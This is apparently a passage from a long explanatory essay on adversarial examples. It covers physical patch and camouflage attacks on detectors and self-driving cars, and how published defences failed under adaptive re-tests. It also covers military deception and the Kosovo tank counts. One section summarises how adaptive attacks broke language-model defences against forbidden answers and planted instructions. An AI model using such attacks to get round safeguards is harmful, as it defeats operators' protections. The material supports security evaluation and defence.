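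Their main evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10. They altered each training picture slightly, so that a standard network put it in a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% of these correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

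In a harder version, every picture from one class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The features a person could see would therefore teach the new network the wrong answer, yet it still scored 43.7%. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second couldn't have learned anything about real pictures from them.

This is strong evidence that fragile features cause some adversarial examples, but they don't cause all of them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use such features. It's also unclear how useful these features are in general. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes later work in which the features performed poorly when networks learned without labels or transferred their learning to a new task. The features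 may be shortcuts that work only for one style of training.

A third explanation is geometric. A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural pictures of one class, such as cats, vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, while the inputs that a standard network classifies as cats with more than 90% confidence vary in about 3,060. Most of those inputs look like noise to a person. The network's "cat" region therefore extends through almost the whole space, and a picture of a dog is never far from it.

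The researchers compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250. They also calculated that, for idealised regions shaped like ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random point to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose from very low to the full 3,072.

The calculation shows that this geometry could make a classifier fragile, but the comparison of real networks is weaker evidence that it does. The researchers sampled a network's "cat" region by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network confidently classified it as a cat. A fragile network needs only a small adjustment, so the samples stay almost as scattered as the noise, which alone would give a dimension near 3,072. The high dimension may therefore be partly a result of fragility.

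The three explanations can all be partly true, as in the original truck program, which is linear, uses fragile features and has many dimensions. The explanations matter most for choosing a remedy. If fragile features cause the errors, a robust classifier may have to ignore some real evidence and so lose some accuracy on ordinary cases.

### From pixels to objects

So far the attacker has edited the image itself. A truck driver can't edit the pixels in an enemy drone's camera. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder who could reach the images inside the enemy's network could probably do something worse, and that physical attacks are more realistic. In a physical attack, the pattern is placed on the object and has to keep working after printing, in sunlight and from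 different distances and angles.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patterns on three real cars. They put a sheet a little over a metre wide on the roof, or laid three long strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a car park from a drone at 60 metres and a street from a tenth-floor balcony. The table shows how much each pattern lowered the detector's confidence that a car was there. The outdoor ranges cover different cars and lighting.

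| Scene and pattern | Random pattern, on a computer | Optimised pattern, on a computer | Optimised pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

The roof pattern worked about as well on the real street as on the computer. The strips were the best design for the street on the computer, but outdoors they did worse than the roof pattern. In the car park, the effect ranged from less than a third of the predicted strength to nearly all of it.

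The random patterns are an important control because covering part of a car with anything may confuse a detector, but Du and colleagues tested them only on the computer. In the car park, an optimised pattern lowered the detector's confidence in a white car by 25%, half the reduction a random pattern had achieved on the computer, so it's hard to say whether the optimisation helped in that case.

Hartnett and colleagues had much less success with printed patches in the Californian desert. They attacked four versions of a detector. On the computer, their larger patch reduced the best version's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 (average precision summarises hits and false alarms over many thresholds, and 1 is perfect), while a random patch of the same size had no effect. For the field test, they printed patches up to four feet square, attached them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and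 filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

The researchers suspect that scale was the main problem. The patterns did cause false detections in close-up phone photos. But in a digital test, shrinking one patch to 89.5% of its size eliminated its effect. Another patch would have been 48 metres wide at the scale of the satellite images used to design it, about 40 times the width of the largest printout. The experiment shows that physical attacks are easy to get wrong, but a better-prepared attacker would have designed the patch for the right scale, so the failure doesn't show that overhead detectors are safe.

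In the successful computer attack, the patch mostly produced false alarms rather than hiding vehicles. The best detector's average precision collapsed, but its average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

More recent attacks cover the whole vehicle. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern to hide a car from the cameras of self-driving vehicles. Designing it took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. In a driving simulator, the pattern cut the target network's average precision from 0.618 to 0.191.

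The researchers then printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig at various distances and angles. The target network lost 49.6% of the detections it had made when the car had normal paint, compared with 30% for an earlier camouflage. Three networks that the researchers hadn't used to design the pattern lost between 42% and 64%. The simulator and field figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much of the effect was lost outside the simulator. The cameras were at ground level, so the result doesn't show that the pattern would work against a drone.

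*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a car with the same attack in a simulator. It succeeded about 10% less often on the model, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones exactly. That is a small loss, but a model is much easier to cover and film than a real vehicle.

These experiments all attacked research networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, instead tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. They reproduced three published attacks that had worked an average of 51.6% of the time against networks other than the ones used to design them, and tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car model, worked every time.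 The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%.

The researchers think one reason may be that three of the four cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have driven past it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might recognise it. If the car gets ten independent looks and the attack has a 90% chance of working on each, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach only 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there, since one error is enough. A false sign with a 10% chance of being recognised on each look would succeed 65% of the time over ten looks.

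Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attacks fooled only one car, which has this memory, and never fooled the only car without it.

### What the "small change" limit leaves out

Researchers limit attackers to small changes because a slightly altered picture of a truck still obviously shows a truck, so nobody has to check whether the correct label has changed. The limit also lets a computer search the permitted changes efficiently. But real opponents don't have to follow this rule. Hartnett and colleagues note that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. They argue that a subtle attack is a realistic threat only if the opponent has no easier or more effective option.

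A real opponent mainly needs the object to keep working. A military truck has to drive and carry its load, but it can do both with mud on its doors, a false roof or a tarpaulin over the back. A spam message can be entirely rewritten as long as it still persuades the reader to pay. These changes may alter nearly every pixel or word, far beyond any limit researchers would call small. The opponent may also have to fool people who are watching, but a truck under a tarpaulin can look ordinary to them too.

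In the formula for worst-case error, Δ(*x*) would have to become the set of all changes that keep the object working and that the opponent has the resources to make. Nobody can list that whole set or calculate the maximum over it. Testers can only search parts of it, and the result depends on how inventive they are.

Real opponents also face limits that the laboratory rule ignores. A truck crew can't set each of 150,528 pixel values, and it doesn't know exactly where the camera will be or how the light will fall. So a classifier's accuracy against a real opponent can be higher or lower than its robust accuracy against small changes. A detector that resists every change of 8/255 might still miss every truck under a tarpaulin, and one with a robust accuracy of zero might do well against a crew that has only a few tins of paint.

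## What happened when published defences were attacked by people who knew them?

Once researchers knew that tiny changes could defeat accurate classifiers, they began to publish defences. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000. A paper proposing a defence usually reported its robust accuracy under some attack. The people who built the defence also ran the attack, and they had little reason to keep searching for a better one once an attack failed, so their figures were likely to be too high.

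From 2017, other researchers re-tested these defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack around it. In a static attack, the attacker reuses an existing attack unchanged.

### The re-tests of 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. A detector is meant to flag altered pictures so that the system can reject them, not to classify them correctly. Against two older, weaker attacks, four of the ten caught between 96% and nearly 100% of altered pictures.

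Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack. Even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. One that had caught 99% of the pictures from simple attacks now caught 81%, while flagging 28% of unaltered pictures. An attacker with a full copy of each detector could evade all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make only slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

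The performance of a detector by Grosse and colleagues depended heavily on what the attacker knew. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker with a copy of the detector got past it every time, with changes about 10% larger. An attacker who knew how the designers had trained it, but had to practise on a version the attacker had built, succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against a similar network with no detector.

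*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of detectors and found that they were not significantly harder to defeat than the individual detectors, even though the attacker had to fool them all.

The next large re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences that had passed peer review that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed all nine were robust against an attacker with a full copy of the network, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

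They could not reduce the accuracy of the other two defences below what was claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples against the network as it learns and train it to classify them correctly. The better of the two, by Madry and colleagues, kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 0.03.

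By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether this had fixed the problem. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They selected the defences for variety of ideas rather than at random, but they reported on every one they chose. All the designers who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

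The table gives the robust accuracy that designers claimed for some of these defences and the robust accuracy measured in the re-test. The pictures and the permitted changes differ between rows, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Defence | Claimed | After re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel value in coarse steps | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Coarse steps plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
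| Cleaning each picture with a second network | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Randomly resizing and padding each picture | 33% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 48% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
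| Blending each picture with others | about 57% | 44% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of expert work, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), they ran it on 49 models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

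The published claims had also put the defences in the wrong order. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models with attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The model with the highest claimed accuracy under attack, 68.7%, scored 36.5% and dropped to seventeenth place. Madry and colleagues' two-year-old network had ranked seventeenth with a claim of 47.0%, but it scored 44.0% and rose to tenth.

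AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In March 2021, the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, include a random element, or solve a new optimisation problem for each input. According to Croce and colleagues, unproven defences of these kinds often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust.

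These exclusions partly reconcile AutoAttack with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A standard attack compares defences fairly when it is known to work on them. For an unusual defence, a good AutoAttack score may mean only that nobody has yet designed the right attack. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

### Why the first tests were too easy

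Hidden gradients were the main fault in the 2018 group. Most attacks use the gradient to decide which way to push each pixel. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before the network receives it, a very small change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. But a slightly larger change moves a pixel to the next level, and enough of those changes still fool the network. The defence makes the errors harder to find but doesn't remove them. Random steps and very long calculations can also spoil the gradient.

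Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a tester suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps
- an attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one with a full copy
- random guessing finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed
- allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

The defence that combined coarse steps with adversarial training showed the second of these signs. Its accuracy was 80% against an attacker with a full copy of the network, but 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. An attacker with a full copy can ignore the extra information, so a properly run attack should have lowered accuracy to 67% or less.

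A reported accuracy can also be impossibly high. The designers of the error-correcting code reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Such an attacker can turn every test picture into the same flat grey. Any classifier must give these identical pictures the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy can't be much above 10%. The attack used in the test must have been failing, yet the designers had presented the same results as evidence that their defence was not hiding gradients.

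Some attacks would have worked if the testers had run them for longer. A score that is still falling when the attack ends is a warning sign. In their designers' tests, the networks trained to differ kept 48% accuracy after attacks of only 10 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues let the attack take larger steps, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they also repeated the attack from three starting points. Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference, so the testers knew they needed a different type of attack, and adding one eventually brought accuracy to zero.

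Bad software can weaken an attack just as much. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks, each scored on how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A tester who used the second library would have greatly overestimated the defences.

The test of the blended-picture defence had a different fault, which was that its designers never properly adjusted their attack to the defence. Much of their paper considers an attacker who doesn't know about the blending, and against that attacker the network's accuracy was 63.4%. Their own adaptive attack reduced this to about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack's calculations and reduced it to 43.9%. The same network without blending had an accuracy of 42.5%, so the defence gave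 almost no protection against an attacker who knew about it.

An adaptive attack should almost always do much better than a static one, which ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is that the attack is poor. Tramèr and colleagues found that defence designers commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. The designers may call such an attack adaptive, but it is close to a static attack on the new defence.

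Designers can also tune a defence on the attacks that they later use to score it. The coarse-step defence was trained against one particular attack, and the 80% figure came from that same attack. A stronger attack reduced the figure to 30%. Adversarial training without coarse steps achieves roughly 50%, so training against the weaker attack had made the network worse at resisting the stronger one.

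A detector tuned in this way may learn a quirk of the known attacks. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined relied on the black borders of the standard digit pictures, which the usual attacks lightened slightly. This had looked like a basic difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector by confining their changes to other features. On colour pictures, which have no such border, they found no detectable difference between natural and altered images.

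Overlap between the attacks used to develop a detector and those used to score it is a warning sign. If the detector catches 99% of examples from familiar attacks but far fewer from an attack its designers had never tried, the lower figure is the better guide to how it could perform against a new opponent, and it may catch even fewer from an opponent who adapts to it.

### Robust accuracy today, and its price

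Robust accuracy has improved since 2020. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with models that had no adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a limit of 8/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. The CIFAR-10 models all date from 2024 or earlier, so a newer one may do better.

The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. The robust model misclassifies 6.4 of every 100, nearly 13 times as many as the ordinary model's 0.5. Most robust models lose more accuracy than this one. The table shows averages for the 166 models that resist attacks that can change each colour value only by a limited amount. The other 20 resist attacks in which the total size of the change is limited. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

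| Benchmark | Limit | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost against the same design | Points lost against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with the same network design better measures how much robust training lowers performance, because the best ordinary models often use different designs or extra data. It is still approximate, because for about half of the 186 models nobody had published a figure for the exact design, so Bunzel had to use a similar one. The last column is more relevant to a buyer who can choose any model.

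Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Suppose the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones, while the most robust model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones right. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only when more than about 7% of pictures are attacked. If an error on an attacked picture is 100 times as bad as one on an unaltered picture, the break-even point falls to about 1 attacked picture in 1,300.

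Even the 75.28% is an upper bound. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score under AutoAttack can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and testers using AutoAttack cannot tell which. They assembled other sets of attacks from a large pool and tried them on 13 defences. When the limit applied to each colour value, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13.

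The researchers also found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. Of two classifiers, one may do better at 8/255 and the other at 12/255. When they varied this limit on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking. A buyer whose opponents may choose a different limit can't identify the best defence from a leaderboard based on only one.

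### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified defences are meant to end this cycle of claims and re-tests. Their designers prove that no harmful change exists within a stated limit, rather than searching for one and failing to find it. Such a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

The two bounds are sometimes close. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit network that its designers had trained with such a proof in mind. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3, AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, and the proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. At the same limit, the small undefended network in Hummel and colleagues' experiment kept only 0.4% accuracy.

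For larger networks, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which several groups developed around 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and gives the commonest answer. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives that answer to a noisy copy, and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the system's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

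*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, giving 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 90%, the guaranteed radius *R* is 0.32.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning answer can't lose many votes. In this example, the winning answer starts with 90% of the votes and keeps at least 68% after a shift of 0.2. The shift must reach 0.32 before that share could fall to 50%. These limits hold for any network and any attack, including future ones.

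Engineers estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong. It also ensures only that the answer won't change, not that the answer is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts only pictures that the system classifies correctly and whose answer it can guarantee won't change.

The guaranteed radius is often small, too. A change of 0.32, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each by about 1.5/255. Altering each by 8/255 gives a change of 1.74, more than five times the radius. More noise can increase the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to classify. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences couldn't yet compete with adversarial training against large changes on CIFAR-10.

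The proof doesn't cover changes beyond the radius. If a crew throws a tarpaulin over a truck, or a camera tilts by a few degrees, the pixel values can change by far more than 0.32 in total. The classifier may still be right, but the certificate gives no reason to think so. Mathematicians can look for similar proofs about tilting because they can describe exactly how it changes a picture, but they can't describe everything a truck crew might try that precisely.

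### Problems without a fixed limit

Language models have the same problem, but more severely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences meant to stop these models from giving forbidden answers or obeying instructions planted by outsiders. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

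Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on defending language models may make even less progress than research on defending image classifiers did. With images, everyone could agree on what an attacker was allowed to change, and a wrong label was plainly an error, yet researchers still haven't solved the problem after a decade. With language models, an attacker may write anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Without a limit on the input or an exact definition of failure, designers have nothing to base a certificate on.

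Scoring is also harder, because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can be wrong. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack may also fool both the judge and the target, and so appear to have failed. A designer could even build the judge into the defence and block whatever it calls harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge missed. Old results are also difficult to check because companies often change their models without announcing it.

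Work on image classifiers supports part of this argument. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Madry and colleagues' network to 75% for the best model in Bunzel's comparison. Researchers could recognise that progress because they had agreed on a limit of 8/255 and a common minimum test. Rando and colleagues therefore want research aimed at scientific understanding to focus on small, exactly defined problems. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a vaguely defined problem can still be valuable if the potential harm is clear.

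They also acknowledge opposing views. Some researchers think the new problems are messier because they are closer to real security, which would make the loss of precision worth accepting. Others think stopping a model from ever doing one forbidden thing may be easier than making a classifier label every picture correctly. This seems plausible for a narrow prohibition, but less so for a rule as broad as "do no harm". Some also think complex systems of safeguards need only work with high probability. That may be enough for many uses, but someone still has to estimate the probability, and an estimate from static attacks could be as misleading as the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

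## How often has military deception fooled observers and sensors?

Historians can seldom say exactly how often military deception worked, because they have to work out from records what an army believed. People can argue for years even about how many tanks an air force hit. By contrast, when Tramèr and colleagues attacked a published defence, they knew the correct label of every picture, so they could calculate exactly how often the classifier was wrong.

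### Whaley's battles

Barton Whaley collected cases of surprise and deception from military histories. In 1980, analysts working for the CIA reviewed 232 engagements in his collection, fought between 1914 and 1973. The attacker used deception in 131 of them and achieved surprise in 123 of those, or 94%.

Some of these attacks would have surprised the enemy without deception, so the 94% figure overstates how often deception works. Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a paper from a 1972 seminar for US military planners, comes with a summary of Whaley's earlier work on 168 battles. In that set, deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of the strategic surprises but only 57% of the tactical ones. It played little or no part in the other 43% of tactical surprises. These percentages are shares of surprises that involved deception, whereas 94% is the share of deceptions that came with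 surprise.

In the earlier set, attackers who achieved surprise suffered on average one casualty for every 15 they inflicted, compared with one for every 1.7 among attackers who didn't. Some of that difference is probably because those who achieved surprise also planned better in general.

Whaley's cases are a convenience sample, and historians are more likely to record a deception that worked. A false radio message that the enemy never heard, or heard and ignored, may leave no trace. Nobody knows how many failed deceptions are missing from the collection, but if it left out 50, the true share followed by surprise would be 68% instead of 94%.

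Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* used a random sample of 40 historical battles, which avoids favoring famous tricks but still depends on what people recorded. It found deception in 30–53% of operations (12 to 21 battles), while earlier estimates were above 80%. The small sample leaves a wide margin of error, but not wide enough to reach 80%. Attackers in the 232 engagements used deception 56% of the time, slightly above Skeffington's range. All these figures count attempts at deception, whether or not they worked.

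The CIA's analysts also looked at false alerts, the repeated alarms that wear a defender down. Surprise followed in 92% of engagements with false alerts and 67% of those without. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from a field manual on battlefield deception, repeats these figures but wrongly describes the 67% as the rate for deceptions without false alerts. The manual also mentions 23 cases that combined deception with false alerts, all of which achieved surprise. If those cases are among the 131 deceptions, then 100 of the other 108 (93%) achieved surprise too, so the 67% must include engagements in which the attacker didn't use deception.

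Much of the gap between 92% and 67% may thus come from comparing attackers who used deception with those who didn't. Among attackers who used deception, 23 out of 23 achieved surprise with false alerts and 100 out of 108 did without them. Even if false alerts made no difference, a group of 23 would have no failures by chance about one time in five. The same arithmetic suggests that roughly 40% of attacks without deception also achieved surprise. Deception still looks useful compared with that baseline, but much less so than the 94% alone would suggest.

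Two cases from the Second World War show how false alerts can work. Before three German warships broke out of Brest in February 1942, the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day, until the operators attributed the interference to atmospheric conditions. In August 1943, the RAF sent eight Mosquito bombers to Berlin along a route familiar from earlier raids. According to the Army manual, they drew 203 German fighters to the city while 597 other bombers set out for Peenemünde, a rocket research site. The RAF lost 40 of the bombers it sent to Peenemünde.

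### Building on what the victim already believes

Deceivers usually exploit a belief that the victim already holds. They did so in 110 of the 131 deceptions and achieved surprise in 106 of those (96%), compared with 17 of the other 21 (81%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison depends on only eight failures, four in each group. Whoever classified the cases also knew how each one had ended, which may have made such a belief easier to find in the successes.

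Probability theory gives a reason to expect deception to work better when it reinforces what the target already believes. Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80% chance that the enemy will land at site A, or odds of 4 to 1. To raise this to 95%, or 19 to 1, a deceiver needs false evidence that seems to the commander 4.75 times as likely if the landing is at A as if it is elsewhere. If the commander had started at 20%, the evidence would have to seem 76 times as likely to produce the same mistaken confidence, which is a sixteenfold increase in strength.

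Before the Normandy landings, Hitler and almost all his senior advisers already expected the invasion near Calais. The Allies knew this from decrypted German messages, so their deception could reinforce the belief instead of having to create it.

The same decrypts showed the Allies that German troops were staying in Norway, and the Allies concluded that their pretended threat to Scandinavia had worked. According to the Army manual, Hitler kept the troops there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny", not because he believed the deception. If so, the Allies mistook a coincidence for a success, and this part of Plan Bodyguard has received credit it doesn't deserve.

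### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to make it stop abuses against the Albanian population of Kosovo. NATO pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet and had no allied army on the ground to help them find targets. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and built decoys. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study for the US Air Force, describes decoy tanks made of milk-carton material and wood stoves with their chimneys angled to look like guns. It also reports that troops disguised real tanks as haystacks.

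People have disagreed ever since about how much equipment NATO hit. The main counts were:

| Count | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450 | Wartime estimate of vehicles and guns hit |
| Yugoslav commander, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | His own statement of losses |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Pilots' claims supported by at least one other source |
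| Survey draft obtained by Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks still at the strike sites |

The June figures came from a slide shown at a briefing at the end of the bombing. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, points out that the slide didn't specify whether NATO had destroyed, damaged or merely attacked these targets. But Defense Secretary William Cohen and a general spoke of destruction and kills at the briefing.

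The figure of 13 came from Lieutenant General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who commanded the Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. He had a reason to play down his losses, and he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, while Lambeth puts the number at two.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, then ordered a review. A team visited the strike sites in Kosovo in July, and a larger group compared pilots' reports with cockpit video, satellite pictures, interviews and the team's findings. The reviewers counted 26 tanks as destroyed because the team had found their wrecks. They had other evidence of hits on another 67 tanks, but no wrecks.

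Newsweek's count of 14 and NATO's count of 26 come from the same wrecks. Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), by Stephen Aubin, explains that the team found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which pilots could easily report as tanks. The dispute is therefore about the 67 hits without a wreck.

### Where were the other 67?

Aubin, who defends the Air Force's count, argues that the Yugoslavs had taken the damaged vehicles away. The surveyors reached the sites between four weeks and three months after the strikes, and armies normally recover what they can repair or strip for parts. In Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the Air Force on the campaign, adds that the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks. Brigadier General John Corley, who led the review, showed reporters video of transporters hauling away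 equipment under tarpaulins.

John Barry, one of the Newsweek reporters, replied in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). He accepted that an army might remove damaged tanks but not that it would "vacuum every crater", and the surveyors had found no debris. They had also looked for drag marks and found none. Corley, the general who led the review, had contradicted his own survey team by telling the press that marks were clearly visible at several sites. *Disjointed War* supports the surveyors' account. It also says the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters, which is hard to reconcile with Grant's figure of a hundred.

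In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019), a pilot, describes visiting six of his strike sites in 2010. Witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen the target itself, but not at the one site where he had inferred it from other clues. Witnesses in one village told him that either the Yugoslavs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away some of the wrecks. His evidence makes it likely that some wrecks were removed, though he calls it anecdotal and biased. He chose sites near main roads, and unexploded bombs kept him out of areas where the Yugoslavs had put many of their decoys.

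The quality of the supporting evidence matters as much as the missing wrecks. Both sides agree that 55% of the strikes NATO accepted, on all kinds of target, had only one source besides the pilot's report. According to Barry, in just over 40% of those cases that source was a flash recorded by a satellite, which shows that a bomb exploded but usually not what it hit. On these figures, at least 22% of all accepted strikes had no independent evidence that a target was there. Aubin replied that Corley considered the single sources strong enough to remove all doubt, but this doesn't answer the objection about flashes.

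Barry and Aubin also disagreed about the weapons. Barry counted 956 bombs and missiles aimed at tanks, only 40 of them precision weapons. Aubin replied that precision weapons had made 81.7% of the tank kills. That would be about 76 of the 93 kills, nearly twice as many as the 40 precision weapons Barry counted could have made at one tank each.

Other records don't settle the matter. According to Lambeth, NATO observers counted 220 tanks leaving Kosovo, but *Disjointed War* states that nobody counted the departing equipment. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reports 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. Estimates of the original number range from 300 to 400. These figures leave 50 to 180 tanks unaccounted for, some of which may have left earlier.

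Yugoslavia also had to declare its weapons every year under an arms-control agreement. Its declared tank total fell by only nine during 1999, from 1,025 to 1,016. That supports a low estimate of tank losses, but it can't be an exact measure, since the surveyors found 14 wrecked tanks. Yugoslavia may have replaced some of them or declared the wrong number.

The 26 wrecks are the firmest evidence. NATO probably also damaged some vehicles that the Yugoslavs recovered, but the figure of 93 is best read as a count of probable hits, some based on weak evidence, rather than of tanks destroyed.

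### How much can decoys explain?

Many accounts attribute the inflated claims to decoys. Lambeth writes that NATO first claimed 150 tanks and that Clark cut this to 110 after learning that many had been decoys. The September review examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, and *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) reports its more detailed breakdown.

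| Result | Reported strikes | Share of 181 |
|---|---|---|
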